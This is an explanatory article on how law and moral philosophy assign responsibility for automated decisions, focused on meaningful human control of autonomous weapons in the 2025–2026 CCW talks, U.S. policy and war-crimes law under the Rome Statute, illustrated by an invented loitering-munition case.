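# Legal definitions of human control and responsibility for automated decisions

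## Two questions about responsibility for an automated decision

An automated decision is one that a computer system produces about a person or a target, whether or not a human reviews it. For example, software may turn down a loan application, flag a benefit claim as fraudulent, or pick out a vehicle from the air and attack it. The longest-running international debate has been about weapons. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. States have discussed rules for such weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose parties decide by consensus. In November 2026, the parties gave a group of experts two more years to draft an instrument and left open whether it will be binding (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*,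 2026).

Much of the argument concerns how much control a human must keep. The best-known standard is meaningful human control, which requires that a human understand a system well enough, and have enough power over it, for its acts to count as under human direction. The British organisation Article 36 put the phrase forward in 2013, and other campaigners and some governments took it up. It appeals partly because people hope a rule about control will also settle who is responsible when a machine does harm. Whether it can depends on what "responsible" means, because the word has several meanings that usually apply together.

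### What "responsible" can mean

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated these meanings with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer examines in a chapter of *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety because that was his job. He drank every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship in the sense that he caused it, though he always blamed the winter storms. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions because he was not insane. A criminal court found him responsible for negligence, and in separate proceedings a civil court found him responsible for the loss of life and property. Hart adds that he is also morally responsible for the deaths.

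All these senses of responsibility apply to the same man, so ordinary speech can use one word for them. With an automated decision, they may apply to different people or things, or to none. A weapon can be responsible for a death in the causal sense, as a storm can be for a shipwreck, but that doesn't establish who is to blame or who must pay compensation.

Legal accountability means being answerable under law, before a court or other authority, for an act or its results. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens gives the standard account of accountability in general, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify some conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences distinguishes accountability from merely providing information, but the forum need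 not impose any. A court martial that questions an officer and then acquits has still held that officer to account. The actor can also be an organisation, so a ministry or a manufacturer can be held accountable even when no single employee is.

Liability is narrower and means a legal duty to pay compensation or suffer a penalty. It may or may not depend on fault, as it does when a negligent driver pays for a crash.

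A person is morally responsible for an act if it is fitting to blame or praise them for it, whatever the law says. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes this as a judgement that the person has certain powers and capacities and that the behaviour arose in the right way from their exercise. Causing a bad result is not enough to make someone responsible. Someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion may well not deserve blame if they had no reason to expect it. This matters for weapons that choose their own targets, because the person who switches one on may not know what it will hit.

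Moral responsibility depends on moral agency, the capacity to understand moral reasons and act on them. Normal adults have this capacity, but most philosophers think that young children and animals do not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* explains that philosophers disagree about what moral agency consists of, with followers of Kant emphasizing reasoning from principles and followers of Hume emphasizing feelings such as sympathy and shame. The entry suggests that moral agency is probably a matter of degree on either account. If so, circumstances might leave an adult with less of it than usual, and some critics of autonomous weapons think this happens to the people who operate them.

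Legal agency requires much less than moral agency. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, defines it as the capacity to create rights and duties through one's own actions. A company has that capacity, whether or not it is a moral agent. A newborn baby does not, because it can hold rights but cannot sign a contract. Fourie separates the two kinds of agency so that lawyers can consider treating an AI system as a legal agent without first deciding that it is a moral one. Under current law, however, an AI system is property, with no duties and no direct liability (*Operational Agency*, 2026), so only a person or an organisation can be held legally responsible for its decisions.

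The legal question is who must answer, pay or be punished for an automated decision. People often confuse two moral questions: who deserves blame, and whether a moral agent made the decision.

### Where law and morality part

A person can be liable for harm without being to blame for it. Under section 3342 of California's Civil Code, a dog's owner must compensate anyone the dog bites who is in a public place or lawfully in a private one, regardless of whether the dog had been vicious before or the owner knew that it had. If a dog that has been gentle for ten years bites a visitor, there may be nobody to blame, because the owner did nothing wrong and the dog is not a moral agent. The visitor still has a claim against the owner.

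An exception in the same section shows how far such rules are a matter of choice. It protects government agencies from these claims when a police or military dog bites someone during an arrest or certain other duties, if the agency has a written policy on the use of dogs. The protection does not apply if the victim had no part in whatever prompted the dog's use and was not suspected of any. The legislature chose to let bystanders keep the claim but not suspects, and it did not need a view about the dog's state of mind to do so.

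The opposite case, blame without liability, comes from Florida. In July 2017 Jamel Dunn drowned in the town of Cocoa while four juveniles and one adult gave no help. Almost a year later the Office of the State Attorney, 18th Judicial Circuit, announced in *No Criminal Prosecution in Cocoa Recorded Drowning of Jamel Dunn* (2018) that there would be no charges. No Florida law required anyone to give emergency assistance in those circumstances. The office had also considered a charge of failing to report a death, but concluded that the offence did not fit. Problems with evidence about the time of death and the use of a video were further obstacles. The state attorney still condemned the young people's "callous disregard for human life". A bill to create a duty to help had failed in the legislature that same year.

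The legal philosopher Michael Moore holds that legal responsibility ought to follow moral responsibility. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this view makes every rule of liability without fault illegitimate, which would condemn a large part of existing law, presumably including California's dog-bite rule. Hart disagreed. He thought the law should give people who are able to choose a reason to behave, and let them find out in advance the legal consequences of their choices. Matching punishment to wickedness is a different task, and people disagree too much about wickedness for courts to do it well.

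### Schwarz's warning and the case against it

In August 2018, the week government experts met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, the political theorist Elke Schwarz published *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems* on a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross. Schwarz granted that agreement on meaningful human control might help settle some questions of legal accountability, and called the concept valuable for legislation. But Schwarz argued that whether people can still act as moral agents when they use these weapons is a grave ethical question that "should not be passed over in favour of consensus on a legal definition".

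That warning contains two claims. The first is that a legal definition and moral agency are different things, so an operator could meet every legal requirement of control without making a moral decision about the killing. Schwarz doubts that operators can make such a decision, because of limits on how people think when they work with computers, what they can know about an AI system's reasoning, and how much time they have. The second is that if diplomats treat the definition as the whole problem, they will stop discussing the ethical question. Someone could accept the first claim and still think that the risk to the talks is small.

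Schwarz's concern would remain even if every strike by an autonomous weapon led to a trial and a payment to the victims. It does not imply that victims will have nobody to sue.

The opposing argument is that courts have assigned responsibility for centuries without settling moral theory. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of ships. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner lives abroad, behind a chain of shell companies. Maritime law therefore allows a claimant to sue the ship itself, and nobody has to believe that the ship is conscious. A court can arrest the ship and, if the owner does not appear and pay the claim, have it or its cargo sold to cover the judgment. In 2017 New Zealand gave the Whanganui River legal personhood in order to govern it better where Māori and state law met, without declaring that the river had a mind.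 Companies also own property and stand trial without anyone having to believe that they have minds.

On this view, injured people suffer if the law waits for philosophers to agree. The parties to the CCW will not agree on a theory of moral agency, but they might agree on what an officer must know and do before activating a weapon. That would give officers fair warning and courts a standard to apply. It also matters little that a machine cannot be liable. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes the strain this puts on compensation law when a highly autonomous object causes harm, but the law can hold a person liable instead, as California does with the owner of a dog that bites someone.

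This argument is hard to resist as a claim about law, but it has a modest form and a radical one. Hart and Fourie take the modest form, setting the moral question aside without rejecting it. Schwarz would object only if the question were then forgotten. Leibo and colleagues take the radical form, treating all personhood, moral or legal, as a status that communities confer because it is useful. They would discard any distinction that makes no practical difference. On their view, once the law has settled who can be sanctioned and for what, there may be no deeper fact about moral agency. The ship's arrest shows that a court can compensate a claimant without finding a culprit. It doesn't settle whether there was one, such as a captain who drank, so it doesn't establish the radical view.

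A position between the camps holds that the two questions don't need separate answers. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, studied the concerns of advocates of meaningful human control and published its findings in Just Security. It listed a gap in accountability and the off-loading of moral responsibility for killing as distinct concerns, then proposed one standard to meet both. The standard requires operators to make informed and conscious decisions, and to know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to be sure that the attack is lawful. It also requires the weapon to be properly designed and tested, and its operators to be properly trained. The think tank gave the example of a fighter pilot who has seconds to fire at an aircraft beyond visual range and relies entirely on sensors and computers. In its view, this pilot still has meaningful control.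 If the pilot's decision is a moral one, then a good legal standard might secure moral judgement as well. Schwarz would question how much judgement the pilot exercises in those seconds.

### An invented case and three tests

In an invented case that later sections return to, an officer activates a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. The officer sets it to search ten square kilometres for two hours. Its target profile, the set of sensor features that the weapon treats as signs of a target, is for military trucks. Within that time, it finds and destroys a matching truck that is carrying civilians.

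The officer chose the area, the period and the profile, but no human chose that truck. The verdict would depend on what the officer knew about civilian traffic on the roads, how well the manufacturer had tested the profile and whether anyone could have called the weapon back, none of which the example specifies.

*Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, describes two initial reactions to a case of this kind. The first is that the person who decided to use the weapon is a better candidate for blame than the weapon is. The second is that it may be unfair to blame that person if nobody could have predicted what the weapon did. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible for harm caused by an automated system.

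To say that a rule on human control "settles responsibility" for the truck could mean any of three things:

1. Someone identifiable answers in law. A court or other authority can name a person or organisation that must explain the strike, pay for it or take punishment for it.
2. That person deserves to. Whoever answers is a fitting target of blame for the deaths, and is not just the nearest person whom the law could reach.
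3. A human moral judgement lay behind the act. Somebody able to weigh moral reasons did weigh them before the weapon struck.

The third test also requires deciding how close the judgement must be to the act. On a strict reading, somebody must have judged whether to attack this particular truck, which nobody does in an autonomous attack. On a looser reading, the officer need only have weighed the risk to civilians in those ten square kilometres over those two hours. Much of the dispute over autonomous weapons is about which reading is right.

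A person can pass one test without passing another. The owner of the gentle dog is legally responsible but deserves no blame. Hart's captain was drunk, and he deserves blame for deaths he may never have thought about. An officer who carefully weighed the danger to civilians, using good information, but turned out to be wrong has made a moral judgement and may deserve no blame for the result.

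## The definition of human control negotiated for autonomous weapons

Heather Roff, a political theorist, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 gave an influential early account of meaningful human control in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper for CCW delegates. They started from two premises they expected most people to accept. The first is that a machine applying force with no human control at all is unacceptable. The second is that someone who presses a fire button whenever a computer signals, with no idea what is going on, does not really control anything. Having a human present is therefore not enough, and "meaningful" stands for whatever else the human must have.

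Roff and Moyes proposed four elements of meaningful human control. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. Its user should have accurate information about the aim, the weapon and the surroundings. A human should be able to judge, act and intervene in time. Finally, somebody should be accountable. If this last element is required, a court can't use a finding of meaningful control to work out who is accountable, because the finding depends on somebody already being accountable.

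### The American alternative

The United States had a rival phrase before Article 36 began its campaign. In November 2012 the Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its internal policy on autonomy in weapons. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive covered weapons that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", and aimed to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that lead to unintended attacks. The January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

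That rule covers design, so a weapon could comply with it even if the operator exercised poor judgement, or none, when using it. The U.S. Department of Defense has a separate rule for conduct, which requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

The word "appropriate" is deliberately loose. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes an American government paper of August 2018, which calls it "a flexible term" because no single level of judgement suits every situation. According to the same paper, judgement over the use of force can mean human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control of it. On this account, the officer in the invented case exercised judgement by choosing the area, the two hours and the target profile. Roff and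 Moyes would want to know more, such as how reliably the munition recognises military trucks and whether the officer could have stopped it.

The directive's 2023 wording may already be out of date, or may soon be. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum that requires the Pentagon to update the directive, as DefenseScoop reported in *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The memorandum allowed 90 days and aimed to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. A week later Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how the department would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise human judgement. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the department met it.

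The Senate Armed Services Committee has approved a draft defence bill that would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, where the phrase would be harder to change than in a directive, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The draft would also require systems that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. A foreign victim of an American strike would not necessarily be able to sue under either phrase, because both concern how a department runs itself.

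### The text of December 2025

The Group of Governmental Experts, which works under the CCW, drafts the international text in Geneva. From 2024 to 2026 its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text" that he revised as the talks went on. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), opens with a warning that its consensus is provisional and does not prejudge what kind of instrument might result, so even a "must" in the document created no new duty by itself.

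The text relies throughout on international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. Three of its principles matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to target only fighters and military objectives. Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to check the target and spare civilians.

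The draft characterised a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counted if a human had set the target's parameters. The draft therefore covers the loitering munition in the invented case, even though the officer chose its target profile.

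Under clause III.6, "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" so that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. The clause uses "is needed" rather than "must" or "should", and it does not specify who has to supply the judgement and control. Clause III.7 lists five measures through which states "should" ensure this judgement and control. The table lists the main clauses and what each would mean for the officer.

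| Clause | Strength | What it would mean in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| III.2 | Prohibition | The officer may not launch if nobody can anticipate and limit the munition's effects as humanitarian law requires. |
| III.6 | "Is needed" | Human judgement and control must fit the situation, but the clause sets no level. |
| III.7A | Should | The officer works within a responsible chain of command, and a human assesses the legal duties, especially as they bear on how the munition finds, chooses and attacks targets. |
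| III.7B | Should | The officer limits the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, so as to foresee and control the effects. |
| III.7C | Should | The munition cannot significantly change its own mission parameters in flight, for example by learning, unless a human intervenes. |
| III.7D | Should | Somebody can deactivate the munition in time, or it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. |
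| III.7E | Should | The munition stays inside a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects. |
| IV.4 | Should | The state tests the munition realistically and trains the officer to understand its abilities and limits. |
| V.1 | Statement of principle | The officer and the state answer for their decisions and cannot pass responsibility to the munition. |
| V.2 | Must | The state ensures that individuals are accountable, including by keeping the munition within a human chain of command. |
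| V.3 | Should | The state provides an understandable interface, guidance and training. |
| V.5 | Must | The state has an effective internal system to investigate and report the strike and to act on the findings. |

Almost all of these clauses address states. They would affect the officer through orders, training and the design of the munition. But humanitarian law already imposes duties on individuals, as noted in clause II.3.

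Clause III.7B would still require the officer to set limits on area and duration, such as ten square kilometres for two hours, but it gives no threshold for either. A hundred square kilometres for a day might also satisfy it in an empty desert, while one square kilometre for ten minutes might be too much beside a market. The officer would have to know something about civilian traffic to judge whether the limits were tight enough.

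Suppose the officer did everything in the table. The area was small, the profile had passed its tests, a lawyer had reviewed the plan, and the munition could be recalled until seconds before impact. It still destroyed a truck full of civilians, because its sensors could not detect who was inside. As far as anyone can tell from the draft, the officer would have exercised context-appropriate control, and the deaths would not prove otherwise. If the officer had instead ignored a report of refugees moving through the area in army trucks, the table would help a court identify what went wrong.

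### Who answers under the December text

Panama's delegate told the final session in 2026 that states need the concept of human control to determine who is legally responsible if an autonomous weapon breaks humanitarian law. The statement appears in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial transcript produced by speech-recognition software. The British delegate similarly described the clauses on control as a framework for how humans maintain legal accountability for a system.

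Yet Box V, the part of the December text on accountability, does less than Panama hoped. Clause V.1 makes states, parties to a conflict and individuals responsible "for their decisions" about autonomous weapons, on the ground that responsibility cannot pass to machines. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots welcomed this principle in *Box V* (2026), its statement to the March session. The principle rules out holding the munition responsible, but leaves open whether responsibility falls on the officer, the commander who approved the mission, the officials who accepted the weapon or the state. It also ties responsibility to decisions, and nobody decided to attack that truck. The officer decided to release a weapon into an area where it might attack such a truck, and whether that is enough to make the officer responsible depends on the rule a court applies.

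Clause V.2 is firmer, since states "must ensure individual accountability" in line with their duties under humanitarian law. A state that took this seriously would record who set the parameters and who approved them, so that those people could be identified after a bad strike. This would do much to settle responsibility in the legal sense, which requires an identifiable person to answer for what happened.

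But under the text, a state "must" ensure that individuals are accountable and only "should" ensure, through the five measures, that humans have control. Read literally, the text would let a government put an officer on trial over a munition that it had never given the officer the means to stop. Clause III.8 reduces the problem slightly, because designers and users "must" take the measures into account, and an officer on trial could presumably cite the missing controls as a defence. Still, the person named as accountable might be whoever was nearest at the time, which is a poor guide to who deserves blame.

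### What changed by September 2026

The group held the last session of its three-year mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026. UNODA, the UN disarmament office, lists a draft report of 7 July, a revised draft of 3 September and the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The final report's official adoption date is 4 September, but delegates stopped the clock that evening. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the meeting ended in the early hours of the next day.

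#### Which weapons count

The new characterisation, in paragraph 25 of the final report, no longer requires the weapons and technology to be functionally integrated. They need only be "operating together", and the system must be capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari calls the result a mixed success. Under the old wording, a military weather station that feeds data to a missile battery would not have been part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. The chair maintained that the new wording has the same meaning, but Sari doubts it. In a network of sensors and computers, a different component may spot the target each time, and each might now count as part of an autonomous weapon because it can contribute.

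This could affect the search for a responsible person. If the system includes a surveillance drone and an analysis program that another unit runs, more people influence what it does and each has less control. Sari also points out that such equipment might need the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires for new weapons.

The chair gave his own reading shortly before adoption, according to a machine-made United Nations transcript. He said that a system's capability matters, not the purpose or primary function for which it was designed. He also explained the expression "specific group of targets", which appears in the same paragraph. A particular formation that the people planning an attack have picked out themselves is a specific group. If they have given the system a category and it works out what to attack within that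 category, the system remains within the characterisation. A profile for military trucks is a category, so the invented case is still covered. If the officer had identified one convoy and sent the munition after it, the munition might fall outside the characterisation on the chair's reading, even though it would still choose which truck to hit.

#### "Control and human judgement"

In the last week the chair suggested replacing "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgement", which attaches "human" only to judgement. According to the United Nations transcript, Israel supported the change because the old phrase, read as a single concept, seemed to suggest "ongoing human control over the operation of the system". Israel wanted humans to be able to exercise judgement through design, mission planning and the decision to activate the system, without supervising every stage. Britain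 also supported the change, arguing that a lawful attack may need other controls besides human mechanisms. Portugal had objected that morning that control must be inherently human. Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the draft made clear that humans exercise the control.

Singapore explained why some states resisted a stronger requirement. One proposal would have required humans to keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore's delegate gave the example of an air defence system facing threats that arrive within seconds, too fast for a person to intervene meaningfully. A rule that demanded intervention there would either forbid the weapon or reduce the human to pressing a button on cue, a role Roff and Moyes set out to avoid.

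The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) took a position under which the word order matters less. Its delegate argued that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. A machine could then steer, as long as the officer could anticipate where it would go and what it would do there. This seems the better legal argument, since the existing duties of distinction and precaution concern what an attack does to people, but it gives less support to the view that a human should choose each target.

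The final text appears to keep the new phrase. Türkiye used it to describe the paragraphs on the evening of adoption, and in den Bosch used it when he presented the report a week later. The change is modest if the text still makes humans responsible for the effects, but it gives a government that prefers automated safeguards a better argument than it had in December.

#### The measures that give control its content

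Delegates also disagreed about whether the measures in the draft were duties. The ICRC insisted that all of them apply to every autonomous weapon, even if the details vary. Canada did not regard them as existing obligations or as a list that states must complete, because circumstances differ. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" and "taking into account" could make safeguards optional. Agreement on the draft's wording would therefore not have settled what a commander had to do.

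Some limits had already been removed by then. The December draft restricted autonomous weapons to "military objects" in clause III.7E. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) treats this as a limit to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other things become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while, then returns to carrying civilians before the weapon strikes. The July draft dropped the limit, and in the final week the ICRC was still asking for its return, along with a reference to the number of attacks a weapon may carry out. The limit might have saved the bus passengers but might not have saved the people in the truck, because a military truck is probably military by nature whoever is riding in it.

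According to Human Rights Watch, the final report also no longer refers to the design and development of these weapons, to ethical considerations, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Those last four terms are not in the December text. They were in paragraph 39(c) of the July draft, which the ICRC described as imposing requirements on how the weapons operate. The wording therefore became stronger over the first half of 2026, but the stronger wording was gone by September.

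The loss of traceability and explainability makes responsibility harder to assign. Traceability would help an investigator reconstruct why the munition attacked the truck, and explainability would help show whether the officer could have expected it to. Without such evidence, the officer may escape deserved blame or be blamed for a defect that nobody can demonstrate. The final text, in den Bosch told delegates, still requires people to be able to understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. That gives some protection, but an officer who understands a weapon beforehand may still be unable to prove afterwards what it did.

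Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text, but does not specify which words each opposed. American policy already requires weapons to be shown to be reliable under realistic conditions, so the United States may have objected more to an international rule than to its aim.

Removing design and development shifts attention towards the people who use the weapon. In December, clause III.8 had required states to take the prohibitions and measures into account at all three stages. *Human Responsibility and Accountability*, a study for a Dutch think tank by Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg (2026), finds that the framework in the final report places few direct obligations on the companies that build autonomous capabilities. If a badly tested profile caused the strike on the truck, the manufacturer could be held responsible only under some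 other body of law, if at all.

The scope narrowed as well. The December draft required compliance with international law, "in particular" humanitarian law. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version covers only humanitarian law, while in den Bosch described it more broadly as international law applicable in armed conflict. Bangladesh had argued for the wider reference because human rights law, state responsibility and international criminal law may also apply to a strike. Some of those branches determine who pays or goes to prison. They apply whether or not the report mentions them, so the change removes only a reminder of those duties.

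At least one clause, on legal reviews of new weapons, seems to have become stronger. It used "should" in December, but by the evening of adoption Türkiye listed it among the paragraphs that use "must".

### How governments read the result

Türkiye joined the consensus on conditions that its delegate read into the record, according to the United Nations transcript. The delegate said that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" (international humanitarian law) and do not require constant direct human control. Türkiye also held that each "must" reflects existing duties and binds a state only as far as existing law already does. On this reading, the same sentence could bind one state but not another. Türkiye, for example, is not a party to Additional Protocol I.

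Türkiye's statement does not bind other governments, and some would reject it. But it is hard to dismiss as eccentric, because the group's mandate left the nature of the instrument open. Even the ICRC, which wants a treaty, told the session that control over a weapon's effects follows from existing rules and is not a new standard. Türkiye and the ICRC disagree about how much those rules already require.

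Russia would leave more to each government. At a preparatory meeting a week after adoption, its delegate called human control an important element in complying with humanitarian law, but said each state should decide for itself on the "specific forms and methods" of that control. These words come from another machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia also saw no convincing case for new restrictions. If each state may choose its own form of control, a foreign court or a victim's lawyer can ask whether the officer followed national rules, but the international phrase does little to help answer that question.

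Austria's delegate told the same meeting that the outcome was "quite below our expectations, with important paragraphs deleted", and that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Austria still considered the agreed elements a solid basis for a treaty and wanted negotiations to begin. Britain and China welcomed the report without mentioning deletions.

The wording allows these readings, which is probably why the states could agree on it. The agreed text provides the officer and the officer's lawyers with shared terms for limits on time, area and type of target, but it does not settle how much control is enough.

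### The Review Conference of November 2026

The final report recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference endorse the elements and decide what the group should do next. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a treaty, 70 of them parties to the CCW, which is a majority of its members. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a resolution at the United Nations. In *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, Løvold (2026) treats this vote as evidence of broad support for international controls.

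A group of seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol (a new treaty attached to the CCW) in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on the question, proposed a longer timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol due at the end. Løvold reports that Schialer circulated this plan on 23 October, less than four weeks before the conference opened.

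A majority could not adopt either plan, because the CCW works by consensus. On 20 November the conference decided that the experts would keep working on a text until 2028, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The parties did not agree to start negotiating a protocol, and they left it to the experts to recommend whether the text should be legally binding. According to JURIST, the conference did not agree on a treaty mandate because the United States and Russia opposed it.

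Austria had warned in September that another mandate for discussion would not resolve the issues left over from the last week of the old mandate. The November mandate goes somewhat further because it calls for a text, but a state that opposes a binding rule can still block one in 2028. Until then, an officer who launches an autonomous weapon has to follow existing humanitarian law and whatever standard of control their government has chosen.

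## How criminal law assigns blame for an autonomous attack

War crimes are serious breaches of humanitarian law for which an international court can imprison a person. Many other breaches lead at most to military discipline or a claim against the state. To get a conviction for a war crime, a prosecutor has to prove a prohibited act, a link between that act and the accused, and a guilty state of mind, called the mental element or *mens rea*. Using an autonomous weapon can make each of these harder to prove, especially the mental element.

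How courts will handle such cases is still partly guesswork. The legal scholar Marta Bo wrote in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) that no prosecutor had yet brought a case over a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or another AI targeting system.

### The prohibited act and the people linked to it

The main text is the *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court*, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC). Article 8 lists the war crimes that the court can try, and two of them might fit the invented case of the truck. One is a direct attack, which means intentionally directing an attack against civilians who are taking no direct part in the fighting. The other is a disproportionate attack, which means intentionally launching an attack while knowing that it will cause civilian harm "clearly excessive"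 in relation to the expected military advantage. The statute's list for civil wars includes direct attacks on civilians but has no equivalent of the disproportionate attack crime.

Under Article 85 of Additional Protocol I, wilfully making civilians the object of attack is a "grave breach", and therefore a war crime, if it causes death or serious injury. The Rome Statute does not require a direct attack to kill anyone, so an officer who launched a munition at refugees and missed could still be guilty under it.

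An attack can also be unlawful because nobody aimed it at a specific military objective, so that it strikes soldiers and civilians alike. Bo (2022), in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, considers such indiscriminate attacks a more likely result of autonomous weapons than direct attacks on civilians. Yet neither treaty makes an indiscriminate attack a war crime in its own right, unless the attacker knows that the harm will be excessive. To get around this, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, in the Blaškić and Galić cases, and the ICC, in the Ntaganda case, treated indiscriminate attacks as direct attacks on civilians. Bo sees a difficulty with this approach, because someone who attacks indiscriminately has usually taken a risk with civilians' lives, whereas a direct attack implies that the civilians were the target.

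Article 25 of the Rome Statute (reproduced in the University of Minnesota's *General Principles of Criminal Law*) limits the court to natural persons, so it cannot try the munition or the company that made it. Excluding the munition is consistent with the UN draft's principle that responsibility cannot pass to machines. A person can be guilty of committing a crime alone, jointly or through somebody else, of ordering it, or of helping with the purpose of making it easier. An engineer who tested the target profile carelessly did not have that purpose. Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) similarly concludes that programmers, designers and manufacturers are directly responsible only as far as they wilfully contributed to the crime.

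It is debatable whether the attack on the truck was the act of the officer who launched the munition. Bo's 2025 article cites Paola Gaeta, a scholar of international criminal law, who thinks it unclear whether an attack caused by the failure of an AI system counts as the act of its user. Ethik und Militär's *Humanity in War* raises the opposite concern, that the link between user and attack is too easy to prove, because the attack need only have depended on some human contribution, such as pressing a button. In the invented case, the truck matched the profile, so the munition did what the officer had set it to do, and a court would probably treat the strike as the officer's act. Gaeta's doubt would apply more strongly if the software had malfunctioned and the munition had hit a bus.

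### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge unless another rule provides otherwise. A person intends conduct if they mean to engage in it. They intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". An officer who launches a munition on purpose intends the launch but does not necessarily intend the deaths that follow.

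The wording clearly covers someone who does not want civilians to die but is practically certain they will. The dispute is over whether it also covers someone who thinks civilians might die, accepts this and goes ahead. Common-law lawyers call this recklessness. Civil-law lawyers have a similar concept, *dolus eventualis*, which stresses that the person has reconciled themselves to the result.

ICC judges first accepted the broader view and later rejected it, as Greipl (2023) recounts in *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes*. In January 2007, at a preliminary stage of the Lubanga case, they held that accepting a risk could satisfy Article 30. In June 2009, the judges in the Bemba case disagreed and required "virtual certainty" about the result. The judges took the stricter view in the Lubanga trial judgment of March 2012, and the court reaffirmed it in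 the Katanga case, according to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025). One trial chamber explained that it must be "nearly impossible" for the person to foresee that the consequence will not occur.

Some scholars still defend the broader reading. Article 22 arguably counts against that reading, because it requires judges to resolve any ambiguity in the definition of a crime in favour of the accused.

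Additional Protocol I uses the word "wilfully", which interpreters have taken to include recklessness, according to Bo's 2022 article. The Yugoslavia tribunal read it that way in the case of Stanislav Galić, a general who commanded forces besieging Sarajevo. A national court that applies the protocol's standard need not follow the ICC's reading of Article 30, so an officer who takes a risk with civilians' lives could be guilty before one court and innocent before another. The ICC can try a war crime only if the state where it happened or the accused's state of nationality accepts its jurisdiction, or if the UN Security Council refers the situation to it.

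### The truck and four states of mind

Suppose refugees have begun to flee through the officer's ten square kilometres in abandoned army trucks. The munition destroys one truck and kills everyone inside. Whether a court can convict the officer depends on what the officer wanted and knew.

If the officer chose the truck profile in order to kill refugees, both treaties support a conviction. The officer might reply that nobody could have predicted which truck, if any, the munition would select. Most of the scholars Greipl surveys would reject this defence, because someone who means to cause a result intends it even if success is unlikely. A minority think that Article 30 also requires the person to know that the result will occur, because it refers to intent "and" knowledge. That reading might help the officer, but less so on a charge of direct attack, where the prosecutor does not have to prove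 a result.

*The officer knew that civilians would be hit.* Suppose reliable intelligence showed that refugees were in every army truck on those roads, and the officer launched anyway to stop the enemy from recovering the vehicles. The officer did not want the refugees dead but was practically certain that some would die, which satisfies Article 30. Choosing the charge is harder, because an army truck may be a lawful target whoever is riding in it. The law would then treat its passengers' deaths as incidental harm, and the prosecutor could charge a disproportionate attack, arguing that destroying an abandoned truck was worth far less than the lives inside. The officer would have a better defence if the truck had been carrying a missile to the front.

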